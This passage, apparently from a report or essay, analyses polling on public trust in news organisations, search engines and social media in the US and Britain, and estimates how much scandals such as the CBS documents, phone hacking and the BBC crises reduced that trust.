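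Other evidence makes a real increase more likely. Republicans account for it. *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reported that their trust rose from 8% to 22%, while Democrats' barely moved. If each poll included about 300 Republicans, the margin of error on their change would be roughly 7 points, half the measured change. Pew Research Center also found a rise that month. In its survey of 14 to 20 September 2026, 62% of Americans had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, 6 points more than a year before. However, *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (Eddy, 2026) reported that this increase was spread across parties and age groups. Trust therefore probably did rise, but nobody can say precisely by how much, and the two pollsters' results differ on whose trust rose.

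The drop from 31% to 28% that set the record low in 2025 is well inside the margin of error, as is the three-point rise in confidence in television news between June 2025 and June 2026. The rebound from 32% to 45% between 2016 and 2018 is far outside it, and the loss of about 40 points since the 1970s is much too large to be explained by sampling error. With more than twenty year-to-year comparisons, about one should exceed the margin by chance even if trust never changed.

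Gallup pooled its polls from 2023 to 2025 to compare age groups, because a single poll contains too few people in each group. In the pooled data, 43% of Americans aged 65 and over trusted the media, compared with 28% or less in each younger group. In the early 2000s, just over half of each of the four age groups trusted the media. These calculations don't account for other kinds of error, such as a badly worded question or a difference between people who answer a pollster's call and people who don't.

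### Confidence in other American institutions

A fall in trust in the news is less notable if trust in other institutions fell at the same rate. Gallup's June list allows a rough comparison, because the same respondents answer an identically worded question about courts, churches and banks.

Between 1998 and 2026, confidence in newspapers fell 16 points and confidence in television news fell 20. Organised religion and the presidency each lost 26 points, and the Supreme Court lost 23. Banks, the medical system and the police each lost 12 or 13, the military lost three, and organised labour ended where it began. News therefore lost more confidence than many institutions, but less than some. In June 2026, average confidence in the 14 institutions that Gallup has rated every year since 1993 was 27%, one point above the record low, and 12 of the 14 were at or near their lowest levels.

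However, percentage points understate the losses of institutions that started with low public confidence. Television news lost 20 of its 34 points, or almost three-fifths, a larger proportion than the church or the Supreme Court lost. Only Congress, which fell from 28% to 9%, lost a larger proportion.

### Other countries and a long British series

The longest American series cannot show whether trust has also fallen in other countries. The widest international comparison comes from the Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. The institute asks online samples of about 2,000 people in each country whether they agree that they can trust most news most of the time. In 2026 an average of 37% agreed across 48 markets, the lowest since 2015.

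The average hides large differences between countries. In the 2025 edition it was 40%, but the share of people who said they trusted most news ranged from 67% in Finland to 22% in Greece and Hungary, and was 30% in the United States. Finland and Greece differed this much even though they had the same search engines and social networks. The survey covered 12 countries in 2015, so some of the change in the average since then reflects which countries joined. Its online samples also leave out people who do not use the internet, which matters more in some countries than in others.

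In Britain, different survey series show different trends in trust. In the Digital News Report, the share of people who trust most news fell from 51% in 2015 to 35% in 2025. The polling firm Ipsos has asked since 1983 whether people in particular jobs can generally be trusted to tell the truth. In the first survey, 63% of Britons trusted television newsreaders and 19% trusted journalists. In 2023, about one in five still trusted journalists.

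The two British results are compatible. People probably take "journalists" to mean newspaper reporters, especially tabloid ones, whereas "most news" includes the BBC, which they may have rated highly in 2015 and less so since. The Ipsos series shows no sign that trust in British newspapers was ever high enough to collapse. In 1983, their reporters were already among the least trusted groups in the country, below the police, judges and the ordinary person in the street.

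## Surveys of trust in search engines and social media

Search engines began with a good reputation, at least among the people who used them. In May and June 2004, Pew's internet project surveyed 2,200 American adults by telephone, using a questionnaire from the polling firm Princeton Survey Research Associates International. Of the 1,165 who had used a search engine, 68% said search engines were "a fair and unbiased source of information" and 19% said they were not. The rest said it depended or had no opinion.

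### What early users knew about search engines

Fallows (2005), in *Search Engine Users*, doubted that this trust was well placed. Only 38% of searchers knew that engines mixed paid results with unpaid ones, and 18% said they could always tell them apart. A third of the people who trusted search engines had heard of paid results, compared with 55% of the sceptics, and there was a similar gap in how many knew that engines tracked searches. This doesn't prove that learning about paid results made people sceptical, since wary people may read more about the tools they use.

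A search engine can show paid results and still be fair if users can recognise them, but often they could not. After a complaint in 2001, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, wrote to search companies asking for clearer labels. Consumer Reports WebWatch later had professional librarians test 15 search engines, and nearly all the librarians had some trouble with headings, links or disclosure statements. In a Pew survey, 45% of searchers said they would stop using an engine if they thought it was unclear about paid results. Many users' trust therefore depended on clear labelling that some engines did not provide. This looks like over-trust, although nobody had measured how far paid results distorted what people found.

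When Pew Research Center asked about fairness again in February 2012, 66% called search engines fair, compared with 68% in 2004. That difference is within sampling error. Over the same period, the share of internet users who searched on a typical day rose from 30% to 59%, and the share of searchers who used Google more than any other engine rose from 47% to 83%.

In 2004, 64% of daily searchers thought search engines were fair, compared with 71% of people who searched less often. Daily searchers grew from 35% of all searchers in 2004 to 54% in 2012. If each group had kept its 2004 opinion, that shift alone would have lowered the overall share who thought so by about one point. The small decline may therefore not mean that many individual users changed their minds.

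Although the average held steady, the share of searchers aged 65 and over who called search engines fair fell from 66% in 2004 to 54% in 2012. Among those under 30, it was 72% in both years. The older group was small in 2004, and many of its members in 2012 were new to the internet, so the two surveys largely covered different older people.

People also kept trusting search engines after bad experiences with them. In 2012, about four in ten searchers had found contradictory results and been unable to work out which was right, and about a third had discovered that the results left out something critical. Yet 55% thought the quality of results had improved over time, and only 4% thought it had got worse. Two-thirds disapproved of search engines using people's past searches to rank their future results. Evidently many people objected to this use of their data but still believed the results were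 fair.

### Whether trust in search ever collapsed

The best-known claim about trust in search comes from the Trust Barometer, an annual international survey by the public relations firm Edelman. *Google leapfrogs old media as most trusted news source* (The Drum, January 2015) reported that trust in search engines as a source of general news and information had risen one point to a record 64%, while trust in traditional media had fallen three points to 62%.

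Despite the headline, Edelman's finding concerned search engines in general, not Google, and applied only to the "informed public", its term for well-off, educated people who follow the news closely. The Drum also wrongly described the 64% as people who named search as their top pick. A two-point lead puts traditional media at 62%, and the two figures add up to 126%, so respondents must have rated each source separately. The comparison is also odd because many of the pages that search engines list come from newspapers and broadcasters. Someone who trusts a newspaper article they found through Google has a reason to rate both highly.

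Edelman's *Government and Media Fuel a Vicious Cycle of Distrust* (2022) put trust in search engines at 59%, three points lower than a decade before. Traditional media stood at 57%, down five, and social media at 37%, down eight. Adding back the losses puts both search and traditional media at 62% a decade earlier, so search led in 2022 mainly because it lost less. The 64% from 2015 can't be used to measure the decline because it covered only the informed public.

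In the Reuters Institute's 2026 Digital News Report, 32% of respondents trusted news in search engines and 37% trusted news overall, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The search figure is about half of Edelman's earlier 59%, and it puts search below news in general, the reverse of Edelman's order. This gap doesn't show that trust in search fell, because the Reuters Institute asks only about news, while Edelman asks about news and information of all kinds. The two surveys also cover different countries and use different answer scales. Edelman usually counts people as trusting if they pick one of the top four points on a nine-point scale.

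The evidence suggests that trust in search engines levelled off, with perhaps a slight decline. Surveys that repeated a question found drops of two points in eight years and three points in ten, while American trust in the mass media has fallen about 40 points since the 1970s. Pew's comparison ends in 2012 and Edelman's in 2022, before Google and its rivals put AI-written summaries above ordinary results, so neither would show any more recent fall.

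People also depend heavily on search. Edelman (2024) asked respondents in 28 countries where they got most of their information about new technologies, and 59% named online searches, ahead of social media at 51% and national media at 47%. This question measured use rather than trust, but experiments on search ranking suggest that people rely on the order of results.

### Social media and national news in Pew's surveys

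Social media never had the good reputation that search engines had. Since 2016 Pew has asked Americans how much they trust the information they get from national news organisations, local news organisations and social media sites. The table, from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen in the Past Year* (2026), shows the share with "a lot of" or "some" trust. The figures in the last column are calculated by subtraction.

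| Date | National news organisations | Social media sites | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 76% | 34% | 42 |
| March 2017 | 72% | 35% | 37 |
| March 2018 | 71% | 33% | 38 |
| July 2019 | 75% | 39% | 36 |
| November 2019 | 65% | 26% | 39 |
| June 2021 | 58% | 27% | 31 |
| August 2022 | 61% | 33% | 28 |
| September 2024 | 59% | 37% | 22 |
| March 2025 | 67% | 41% | 26 |
| September 2025 | 56% | 37% | 19 |
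| September 2026 | 62% | 38% | 24 |

Between 2016 and September 2025, the gap between Americans' trust in national news and their trust in social media narrowed by 23 points, mostly because trust in national news fell 20 points. Trust in social media rose only three. The gap widened in 2026, when trust in national news rose six points and trust in social media rose one.

Trust in social media was a little higher in 2026 than in 2016, and it was higher in July 2019 than in March 2018, despite the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data. It reached its low of 26% in November 2019, after a four-month fall of 13 points for social media, 10 for national news and six for local news. Trust in all three jumped in March 2025 and dropped back by September. Trust in sources as different as a local paper and a Facebook feed seldom rises or falls in the same few months, and Pew notes that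 its question wording has changed over time, so part of each of these changes may come from the survey itself.

The gap is more dependable than either column, because an error that shifts both answers by similar amounts mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The gap changed by only three points in the second half of 2019. The 2016 social media figure in the first row leaves out adults who did not use the internet. They would probably have trusted social media less, so the true gap that year may have been slightly wider than 42 points.

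The gap between trust in national news and trust in social media has narrowed among supporters of both parties since 2016, but more among Republicans. In 2016 the share of Republicans who trusted national news was 38 points higher than the share who trusted social media. By September 2024 the gap was three points, with 40% trusting national news and 37% trusting social media, and it has since grown to 13. Among Democrats the gap was 47 points in 2016 and is now 33. Republicans' trust in social media had already dropped to 22% in late 2019, more than a year before the big platforms suspended Donald Trump's accounts. It was 19% in June 2021, rose to 45% by March 2025 and is now 37%.

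Democrats and Republicans now trust information on social media at nearly the same rate, 40% and 37%. Age divides people far more. In September 2026, 52% of adults under 30 had at least some trust in information from social media, against 25% of those aged 65 and over. Trust in national news is higher among the older group, at 70% against 60% of adults under 30. The gap between trust in national news and trust in social media is therefore 45 points among older adults but only eight among those under 30.

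Younger adults' higher trust in social media could mean that trust will grow as they replace their elders, or that people become warier as they age. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Younger adults also use social media more for news, and it is unclear whether they trust it because they use it or the other way round.

### Ratings of single platforms

Americans rate YouTube and TikTok very differently, but a question about "social media sites" covers both. In May 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 2,102 adult citizens how trustworthy they found the news on each of several platforms. Its net score is the share calling a source trustworthy minus the share calling it untrustworthy.

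| Platform | Net trust, May 2026 |
|---|---|
| YouTube | +7 |
| X | −21 |
| Facebook | −24 |
| Truth Social | −24 |
| Snapchat | −27 |
| TikTok | −32 |

Facebook's score of −24 does not mean that most people distrust it. The score would be −24 if 20% called it trustworthy, 44% called it untrustworthy and 36% gave neither answer. Net scores also exaggerate changes in trust, because they fall by two points for every 1% of people who switch from trust to distrust. The platforms' average fell from −8 in 2025 to −15 in 2026, which may amount to only three or four points of lost trust. The fall therefore conflicts less with Pew's flat trend than it first appears to.

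YouGov does not say why YouTube does so much better. The reason is probably that YouTube carries full programmes from established broadcasters alongside other videos, though the poll did not test this. The viewers in San Jose who believed television because they could see events happen suggest that people may simply find video convincing, but this is a less likely explanation because TikTok is also video and came last.

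Party affects views of some platforms more than others. Truth Social, which Trump founded, has an overall score of −24, but Republicans gave it +12 and Democrats gave it −46. Political disagreement explains the other scores less easily. TikTok has the lowest score in the table, even though Democrats like it better than Republicans do.

### Why people get news from sources they distrust

The Reuters Institute (2026) found that social and video networks had overtaken television and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most common route to news across its 48 markets. The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media* (2026) gives the figures as 54% for social and video platforms and 51% for news sites and apps. Yet only 22% of respondents in the same survey said they trusted news on social media.

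Even if everyone in the 22% also got news from social media, at least 32% of respondents, or about three in five of its users, must have used it without saying they trusted it. Some of these will have given a neutral answer rather than saying they distrusted it.

One likely reason is that people often come across news on social media by accident, while looking at friends' photographs or watching something funny. Someone who buys a newspaper has chosen that newspaper, but a person can get news from Facebook without choosing it as a news source. Pollsters count both as use. In YouGov's poll, 60% of Americans had got news from social media in the past month and 56% from television, and seeing a single story in a feed would be enough to put someone in the first group.

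Accident is unlikely to be the whole explanation. YouGov notes that some of the news people get on social media may come from news outlets, and someone who watches a BBC report on Facebook may trust the BBC but not Facebook. How often this happens depends on the platform. The Reuters Institute found in 2023 that journalists and news organisations were still central to news on Facebook and Twitter, while users of TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat paid more attention to celebrities and influencers. American ratings fit this pattern only loosely, because Facebook's score is barely better than Snapchat's.

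People may also distrust how a platform chooses what to show them, rather than the posts themselves. The 2023 survey found widespread scepticism about the algorithms that select what people see. Edelman's respondents ranked social media companies last of 17 industries, with 49% trusting them to do what is right, though this was up five points from a year earlier. People with these doubts can do little about them except leave the platform, and they would then lose their friends' posts too.

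A source can be both widely used and widely distrusted if its users and the people who distrust it are partly different groups. Fox News was the most widely used of the 48 news outlets in YouGov's poll, with 36% of Americans getting news from it in the past month, but its net trust score of −10 was among the three worst. Republicans watch and trust it, while Democrats mostly do neither. Age may partly explain the same pattern for social media, since Americans under 45 are the most likely to get news there and older people are the least likely to trust it. But the split cannot be complete, because three in five social media users do not say they trust it.

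The polls also group people who check a claim elsewhere with people who repeat it without checking, so wide use of social media for news does not show that many people rely on it.

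## What scandals did to trust

Scandals are an obvious explanation when trust in a news source falls, and psychology offers a reason to expect the harm to last. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people judge risks, argued in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. He applied it to disputes over hazards such as nuclear power, and blamed those disputes on distrust rather than public ignorance. In his research, bad news about nuclear energy lowered people's stated trust far more than good news raised it. This is partly because bad news is easier to see. An accident happens on a particular day and reporters write about it, but nobody reports another year of safe running. People also tend to find bad news more credible.

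Later studies found the same asymmetry but suggested that it has limits. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon questioned 396 Britons about genetically modified food and found that negative events had a larger effect than positive ones. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found evidence that people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad. A person who already trusts a source may discount a bad report about it.

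All of this research used questionnaires about industries. If the principle also holds for news, a scandal should cause a sharp fall in trust followed by a slow recovery or none. Scandals can test only half of the principle, because there is seldom good news of similar size to compare them with.

### Readings before and after, and a comparison

Measuring the effect of a scandal takes one reading of trust from before it and one from after, both from the same question. It also takes a comparison series, which tracks trust in something that was exposed to the same wars, elections and changes in polling method but had no part in the scandal. The estimate is then:

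*effect of the scandal = change in trust in the accused source − change in the comparison series*

Measuring how much a scandal damaged trust requires a comparison that the scandal did not affect, which is hard to find. If viewers who lose trust in one broadcaster also lose some trust in its rivals, subtracting the rivals' decline underestimates the damage. Surveys taken three years apart are also weaker evidence than surveys taken two weeks apart, because more unrelated events can change trust in between.

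A single poll taken after a scandal can mislead badly because it has no baseline or comparison. Full Fact's *Has trust in UK journalism increased significantly?* (2012) describes two polls on Britain's phone-hacking scandal with opposite results. In late 2011, 58% of people told YouGov that the scandal had reduced their trust in newspapers. Weeks later, Edelman announced that trust in the British media had risen from 22% to 37% in a year. Edelman's figure came from a small sample of its "informed public", and the rise only returned trust to its 2008 level. YouGov's question allowed people who had never trusted newspapers to say that hacking had reduced their trust, simply to show disapproval.

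Question wording causes similar trouble. *Value of BBC News*, a study on the British government's website, found in early 2025 that 67% of adults trusted the news a great deal or a fair amount. The Digital News Report's figure for Britain that year was 35%. Treating these as "before" and "after" figures would suggest a collapse that never happened. The worst polls do not sample the public. After the BBC's troubles in November 2025, the news and entertainment website JOE (2025) reported that 75% of people could no longer trust the corporation, but only visitors to JOE's site had voted.

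### The rigged quiz shows, 1958–59

Producers of television's big-money quiz shows in the late 1950s supplied contestants with questions in advance, while millions of Americans believed the contestants were answering from their own knowledge. American Heritage's *The Quiz-Show Scandal* recounts that producers did this for Herbert Stempel, an opponent of Charles Van Doren. Van Doren, a young English instructor at Columbia University and the most admired contestant, confessed in November 1959. President Eisenhower, quoted by PBS, called the deception "a terrible thing to do to the American public".

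The research firm Sindlinger polled the country for the trade magazine Broadcasting just before and just after the confession. After the first poll, Broadcasting's *Week in Brief* (1959) announced "Hardly a scratch in tv's image". Between the two polls, Broadcasting reported, the share of people who said they had changed their opinion of the television industry rose from 18.9% to 50.9%, although Sindlinger did not ask in which direction or by how much. The share who found quiz shows educational and entertaining and wanted them back fell from 57.4% to 39.9%, and the share who thought Columbia should dismiss Van Doren tripled to 45.7%.

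The damage seems to have been limited to the quiz shows. In an Elmo Roper survey five weeks later, 64% of respondents chose the statement that the practices were very wrong but that "you can't condemn all of television because of them", and only 4% thought they showed how bad television was. Broadcasting reported that 41% considered rigged quiz shows a serious moral problem rather than a minor one. Of the twelve public issues respondents sorted this way, only disc jockeys taking money from record companies ranked lower, and fixed boxing matches ranked slightly higher.

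Roper was working for the television industry, which had an interest in this result. There are no earlier results for his question about which medium people would believe, so nobody can say whether television would have beaten newspapers in 1959 without the scandal. But television led two years later and its lead then grew, which rules out lasting harm to its standing against newspapers. Roper suggested that the public had noticed that the headlines about television's dishonesty came from its competitors. Viewers may also have judged quiz shows separately from news, with good reason, since a producer who wants an exciting contest has a motive to cheat that a newsreader lacks.

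### Janet Cooke's invented story, 1981

In September 1980 the Washington Post published Janet Cooke's report on an eight-year-old heroin addict. It won a Pulitzer Prize the following April, and within days Cooke admitted that the boy did not exist. The Post returned the prize.

Gallup's figures are usually cited alongside this scandal. Confidence in newspapers fell from 51% in 1979 to 35% in 1981, according to ScheerPost (2022), a left-wing news site that dates the fall to the start of the Reagan years and does not connect it with Cooke. The drop is large, but the readings are two years apart, and confidence in other American institutions also fell sharply in that period. Other journalists were in trouble in 1981 too. The machine-written summary of an article in a New Zealand newspaper, the Press (1981), lists the resignation of a New York Daily News columnist over a false story and an apology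 by the Post for a gossip item about former president Jimmy Carter. Without readings from just before and just after Cooke's confession, her effect on trust is unknown.

The Jayson Blair scandal seems to have had little effect on public trust in the news. Blair resigned from the New York Times in May 2003 after inventing and plagiarising stories. In a Gallup poll that February, 39% of people said news organisations get the facts straight, and three weeks after he resigned 36% did (Gallup, 2003). Each poll covered about 1,000 people, so a three-point fall is within sampling error. Trust may have changed little partly because few people were paying attention: 7% were following the story very closely, and 39% were not following it at all.

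In the same series, the share who thought news organisations got the facts straight had changed much more around the disputed presidential election of 2000. It was 50% in July 1998 and 32% in December 2000, during the fight over Florida's votes. Between the two polls, Gallup began to vary the order of the two answers, which may account for some of the drop. Even so, one person's lies at the country's leading newspaper seem to have affected trust less than a confused and widely watched election.

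### CBS and the National Guard documents, 2004

On 8 September 2004, eight weeks before a presidential election, CBS broadcast a report by its anchorman Dan Rather about George W. Bush's service in the Texas Air National Guard during the Vietnam War. The report relied on documents that nobody could authenticate, and CBS later apologised.

This case has the best comparison series of the eight. In 2002 Pew had asked Americans to rate how far they could believe each network's anchorman on a scale from 1 to 4, and Gallup (2005) repeated the question less than two weeks before Rather left the programme. The share who gave Rather one of the top two ratings fell from 71% to 52%, his lowest score in twenty years. Peter Jennings, who did the same job at ABC, went from 70% to 68%. The third anchorman of 2002, Tom Brokaw of NBC, had retired by then. Jennings thus provides the comparison:

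*effect on Rather = (52 − 71) − (68 − 70) = −19 + 2 = −17 points*

Different organisations ran the two polls, but any quirk in their methods should have affected both men alike. A 17-point difference is also far too large to be sampling error. By 2005, Republicans and Democrats were 27 points apart on Rather's believability, and closer on Jennings. The scandal therefore hurt Rather a good deal and barely affected his closest rival. It is impossible to know how long the loss lasted, because Rather left the job.

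The damage to trust in the wider media is harder to judge. Gallup asked 1,022 adults about the mass media five days after the broadcast, when others had challenged the documents but CBS had not yet apologised. Trust had fallen from 54% to 44% in a year, after staying between 51% and 55% since 1997. Gillespie (2004), in *Media Credibility Reaches Lowest Point in Three Decades*, called the role of CBS a matter of speculation. Trust fell by 13 points among Republicans, who had most reason to resent the report, but it also fell by nine among independents and seven among Democrats. The timing also counts against attributing the fall simply to the scandal, because five days is very little time for a dispute about typefaces and memos to reach most of the public.

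The election could also explain the fall in trust. Gallup (2014) found that trust in the media tended to dip in election years and recover afterwards, though the swings were not large. Neither the election nor the CBS broadcast accounts well for a ten-point fall. Two weeks after the broadcast, 55% of Americans were at least somewhat confident that CBS reported accurately and 52% said the same of other news organisations, so people were not singling out CBS at that stage. Most (56%) thought the report was an honest mistake caused by careless checking, and 64% opposed firing Rather. His personal rating probably suffered later, after the apology and months of criticism.

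### Phone hacking in Britain, 2011

In January 2007 British courts convicted two people for hacking voicemail messages, but the press gave the case little attention. In July 2011 the public learned that journalists at the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid, had hacked the phone of Milly Dowler, a murdered teenager. The paper closed within days, and a public inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson followed.

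YouGov asked about trust in several professions for the University of Nottingham in November 2010 and repeated the survey at the university's request in July 2011. The first survey had 2,012 respondents, according to Press Gazette's *Survey shows five per cent of Britons trust tabloid journalists* (2011). An inquiry document published by Discover Leveson includes the other professions.

| Group | Trusted, November 2010 | Trusted, July 2011 |
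|---|---|---|
| Broadsheet journalists | 54% | 41% |
| Tabloid journalists | 7% | 5% |
| Senior police officers | 68% | 65% |
| Local MP | 41% | 46% |
| MPs in general | 17% | 24% |

The broadsheets (the Times, the Telegraph, the Guardian and their like) lost 13 points, even though a tabloid was to blame and the Guardian had led the exposure. The tabloids lost only two points, but they had started with seven, so the proportional losses were close, at 24% for the broadsheets and 29% for the tabloids. If readers held the whole press responsible, they withdrew trust from papers that had done nothing wrong, which is a move towards under-trust.

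None of the other groups is a clean comparison. The scandal also involved the police, because reporters were accused of bribing officers. Trust in politicians was probably recovering after their expenses claims were exposed in 2009. Full Fact cites surveys for the Committee on Standards in Public Life that showed unusually high trust in journalists in 2010, perhaps because newspapers had broken the expenses story. Part of the 13-point fall may therefore have been a return to normal.

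YouGov's own tracking question gives a smaller estimate of the damage from hacking. By about 2010, according to Prospect's *Number cruncher*, trust in broadsheet journalists had fallen 24 points from its 2003 level of 65%, to 41%. It was 35% at the height of the scandal and 38% by November 2012. On these figures, hacking lowered trust by about six points, half of which returned in sixteen months. The fall over the preceding seven years was four times as large.

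*Trust, newspapers and journalists* (Cathcart, 2017), a review of the British surveys, also found that trust in all three classes of newspaper dipped in mid-2011 and quickly recovered. Trust even seemed to rise a little during the inquiry, when witnesses were describing press misconduct every week. Gallup found the opposite pattern, as reported in *Snapshot* (Morales, 2012). Britons' confidence in the quality and integrity of their media stayed between 38% and 42% from 2005 to late 2011, including the first two readings after the Dowler revelation, and dropped to 33% only after the inquiry opened. That last reading came from 600 people, with a margin of error of nearly five points, so the drop may be partly noise.

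The kind of wrongdoing may explain why trust moved so little. Most of the surveys asked whether journalists tell the truth, and a story taken from an illegally hacked voicemail can still be true. Views of the media's conduct changed much more. Cathcart cites the anti-corruption group Transparency International, which found that the share of Britons who called the media the most corrupt institution rose from 39% to 69% in three years. People could reasonably conclude that tabloid reporters were corrupt without changing their view of whether the stories were accurate, especially as so few had believed them to begin with.

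### The BBC in 2012 and 2025

Jimmy Savile, a BBC presenter and charity fundraiser, was still popular when he died in 2011. In October 2012 the public learned that he had sexually abused children for decades, and that the BBC programme Newsnight had dropped an investigation into him. The following month Newsnight broadcast an allegation of child abuse that led people online to accuse an innocent politician, and the BBC's director-general, George Entwistle, resigned.

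Trust in BBC journalists to tell the truth fell 13 points in a fortnight, to 44%, and for the first time in YouGov's series more people distrusted than trusted them. Peter Kellner, YouGov's president, wrote in *The problem of trust goes far wider than the BBC* that the rows leading to Entwistle's resignation had done more harm than the failure to report Savile's crimes. That fits the hacking case. A false report bears more directly on whether journalists tell the truth than a suppressed one does.

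Trust in ITV's journalists also fell in that fortnight, to 41%, so they are an imperfect comparison for the BBC's. Subtracting ITV's fall from the BBC's would understate the damage if the BBC's troubles had spilled over to ITV, but ignoring it would overstate the damage if something else had lowered trust in all television news that autumn. Kellner preferred the first explanation, suggesting that a scandal in one organisation damages others in the same medium. From 2003 to 2012, ITV's journalists lost 41 points and the BBC's lost 37, although ITV News had faced nothing like the same criticism. Most of the BBC's loss also came before Savile's crimes were known, as trust in its journalists had already fallen 24 points, to 57%, just before November's drop.

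Cathcart thinks the 2003 figures, taken in the month of the Iraq invasion, may have been abnormally high, because a rival series shows no such peak. He puts the usual level of trust in BBC journalists after 2007 at about 60% and finds that the Savile dip soon passed. The BBC's own tracking survey also shows a recovery, but five years after the scandal trust was still a little below its level of early 2012, though higher than in 2004 (BBC, 2017). After the 2019 general election, YouGov's rating for the BBC was 44%, the same as its low during the Savile crisis and seven points lower than in October of that year. Trust in all journalists had also fallen.

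The second BBC crisis concerned an October 2024 edition of the documentary series Panorama. Its editors had joined separate parts of Donald Trump's speech of 6 January 2021, and the BBC later acknowledged that the result was misleading. In November 2025 the Daily Telegraph published a leaked memo about the edit. The director-general, Tim Davie, and the head of news, Deborah Turness, resigned on 9 November (Martin, 2025, *BBC bosses resign amid fury over Trump documentary edit*).

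The polling firm Find Out Now tracked trust in the BBC throughout the year, and found that 33% of people trusted it in January and 35% at the start of November. The day after the resignations, it asked a new question, whether people trusted BBC News to provide "high-quality and impartial news coverage", and 28% did. Surmon (2025) gives both results in *BBC polling*. The seven-point gap between the two November results, ten days apart, does not necessarily show a fall in trust, because the second question set a higher standard. Someone who trusts the BBC's facts might still doubt its impartiality.

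The Reuters Institute's *United Kingdom* (2026), part of its Digital News Report, offers the best available comparison. It found that trust in individual British news brands had changed little since 2025, when 60% trusted BBC News, but trust in news in general had fallen five points to 30%. If the Panorama affair had caused that drop, the BBC's rating should have fallen most.

Most Britons were not very interested in the controversy. About a quarter were following the resignations closely, and only 2% named the controversy as the story they had noticed most that week, according to YouGov's *The public tend to say the BBC director-general and CEO of news*. Ten times as many named the accidental release of prisoners. Opinion about the BBC was also already firmly divided by party, and the people most offended by the edit already had little trust in it. Pickering, Sunahara and Hansen (2025) surveyed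 thousands of people each month for 19 months for *Trust in Public Service Broadcasters*, and found Conservative voters much less likely to trust the BBC than Labour or Liberal Democrat voters. In YouGov's poll, 73% of voters for the right-wing party Reform thought the BBC favoured the left.

### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica, and Google after the rulings

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of those users had never taken the quiz, but their friends had. Until then, many users had assumed that only their friends would see what they shared with them.

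Facebook users' stated trust in the company on privacy had the largest fall of any case here. In 2017, 79% of users surveyed by the Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, agreed that Facebook was committed to protecting their personal information. In April 2018, 28% did. But use of Facebook hardly changed, according to the company's own results. About 184 million people in the United States and Canada used it each day at the end of 2017, and 186 million did a year later. In Europe the number dipped by a few million in the middle of 2018, when new privacy law also took effect, and recovered by December. These counts would miss users who stayed but shared less. Press Gazette (2026) reported that 67% of people in a group of major news markets still used Facebook, which was also the leading social network for news.

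Trust in what people read on social media showed no lasting drop after the scandal either. In Pew's surveys, it was slightly higher in July 2019 than in March 2017, and trust in national news rose by about as much. Pew asked about social media as a whole, so a loss of trust confined to Facebook might not show up. Still, people evidently judged separately what Facebook does with their data, whether its posts are true, and whether to keep using it.

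Google is a more unusual test because regulators and courts, rather than reporters, established its wrongdoing. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own shopping service above its rivals' in search results. In August 2024 an American federal judge ruled that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The European finding bears directly on trust because it contradicts the belief that search engines are fair and unbiased, whereas the American ruling concerned contracts, so a user could accept it and still trust the search results.

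Edelman's international figures allow a rough check on the European case. Trust in search engines fell three points in the decade to 2022 and trust in traditional media fell five, so search did two points better by the subtraction used for Dan Rather. But the figures cover a whole decade, many countries and every search engine, so they would not show a brief dip in Europe in 2017. Pew had last asked its question about fairness in 2012. Nobody seems to have asked Americans the same question shortly before and after the 2024 ruling, so there is no direct measure of its effect.

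### Whether the damage spread, faded or began a decline

| Scandal | What people said | Before | After | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz shows | Wanted the shows back | 57%, just before Van Doren's confession | 40%, just after it | None |
| Janet Cooke | Confident in newspapers | 51%, 1979 | 35%, 1981 | Other institutions also fell |
| CBS documents | Believed Dan Rather | 71%, 2002 | 52%, 2005 | Peter Jennings, 70% to 68% |
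| Phone hacking | Trusted broadsheet journalists | 54%, 2010 | 41%, 2011 | MPs, 17% to 24% |
| Savile and Newsnight | Trusted BBC journalists | 57%, autumn 2012 | 44%, a fortnight later | ITV journalists also fell |
| Panorama edit | Trusted the BBC | 35%, early November 2025 | Same question not yet repeated | None |
| Cambridge Analytica | Trusted information on social media | 35%, 2017 | 39%, 2019 | National news, 72% to 75% |
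| European ruling on Google | Trusted search engines | 62%, about 2012 | 59%, 2022 | Traditional media, 62% to 57% |

The loss of trust spread beyond those involved in the British scandals but not in the American television ones. Some of this contrast comes from the questions. Gallup asked about Rather by name, so respondents could blame him alone, whereas YouGov asked about "journalists on upmarket papers", a group whose members few people could list. The British public may have generalised from one newspaper to all of them, or many respondents may have been thinking of the scandal on every question that mentioned journalists. Only surveys that ask about both named outlets and whole classes of outlet could settle this.

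Most falls in trust that were measured again later faded within months or a few years. This supports only part of Slovic's principle. Trust in BBC journalists dropped 13 points in a fortnight, faster than good news has raised it in these series, but it recovered without any remarkable good deed by the BBC. Perhaps people surveyed during a scandal are reacting to the headlines more than giving a settled judgement, and their trust returns when the headlines move on. There is little evidence of permanent loss. That evidence might have been strongest for Rather and the News of the World, but it is missing because Rather lost his post and the paper closed.

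Most of the scandals came when trust was already declining. Confidence in American newspapers was falling along with confidence in other institutions when Cooke confessed, and the British broadsheets had lost far more trust before July 2011 than they lost that month. The exception is September 2004, when American trust in the media fell below the range it had kept for seven years and never regained a majority. If any of these scandals began a decline, it was the CBS broadcast, but the poll came so soon after it, and so close to an election, that CBS cannot be blamed for the whole drop.

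Small effects could still add up. Kellner thought that scandals over journalism, war, politicians' expenses and banking had combined to persuade Britons that people in power were in it for themselves. A permanent loss of one point after a single scandal would be too small for these polls to detect, but twenty such losses would account for half of the American decline since the 1970s. However, these scandals are among the most notorious of the past seventy years, and pollsters are most likely to look for a fall in trust when they expect one, so the typical scandal probably reduces trust by less.

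## Studies of why trust in news fell

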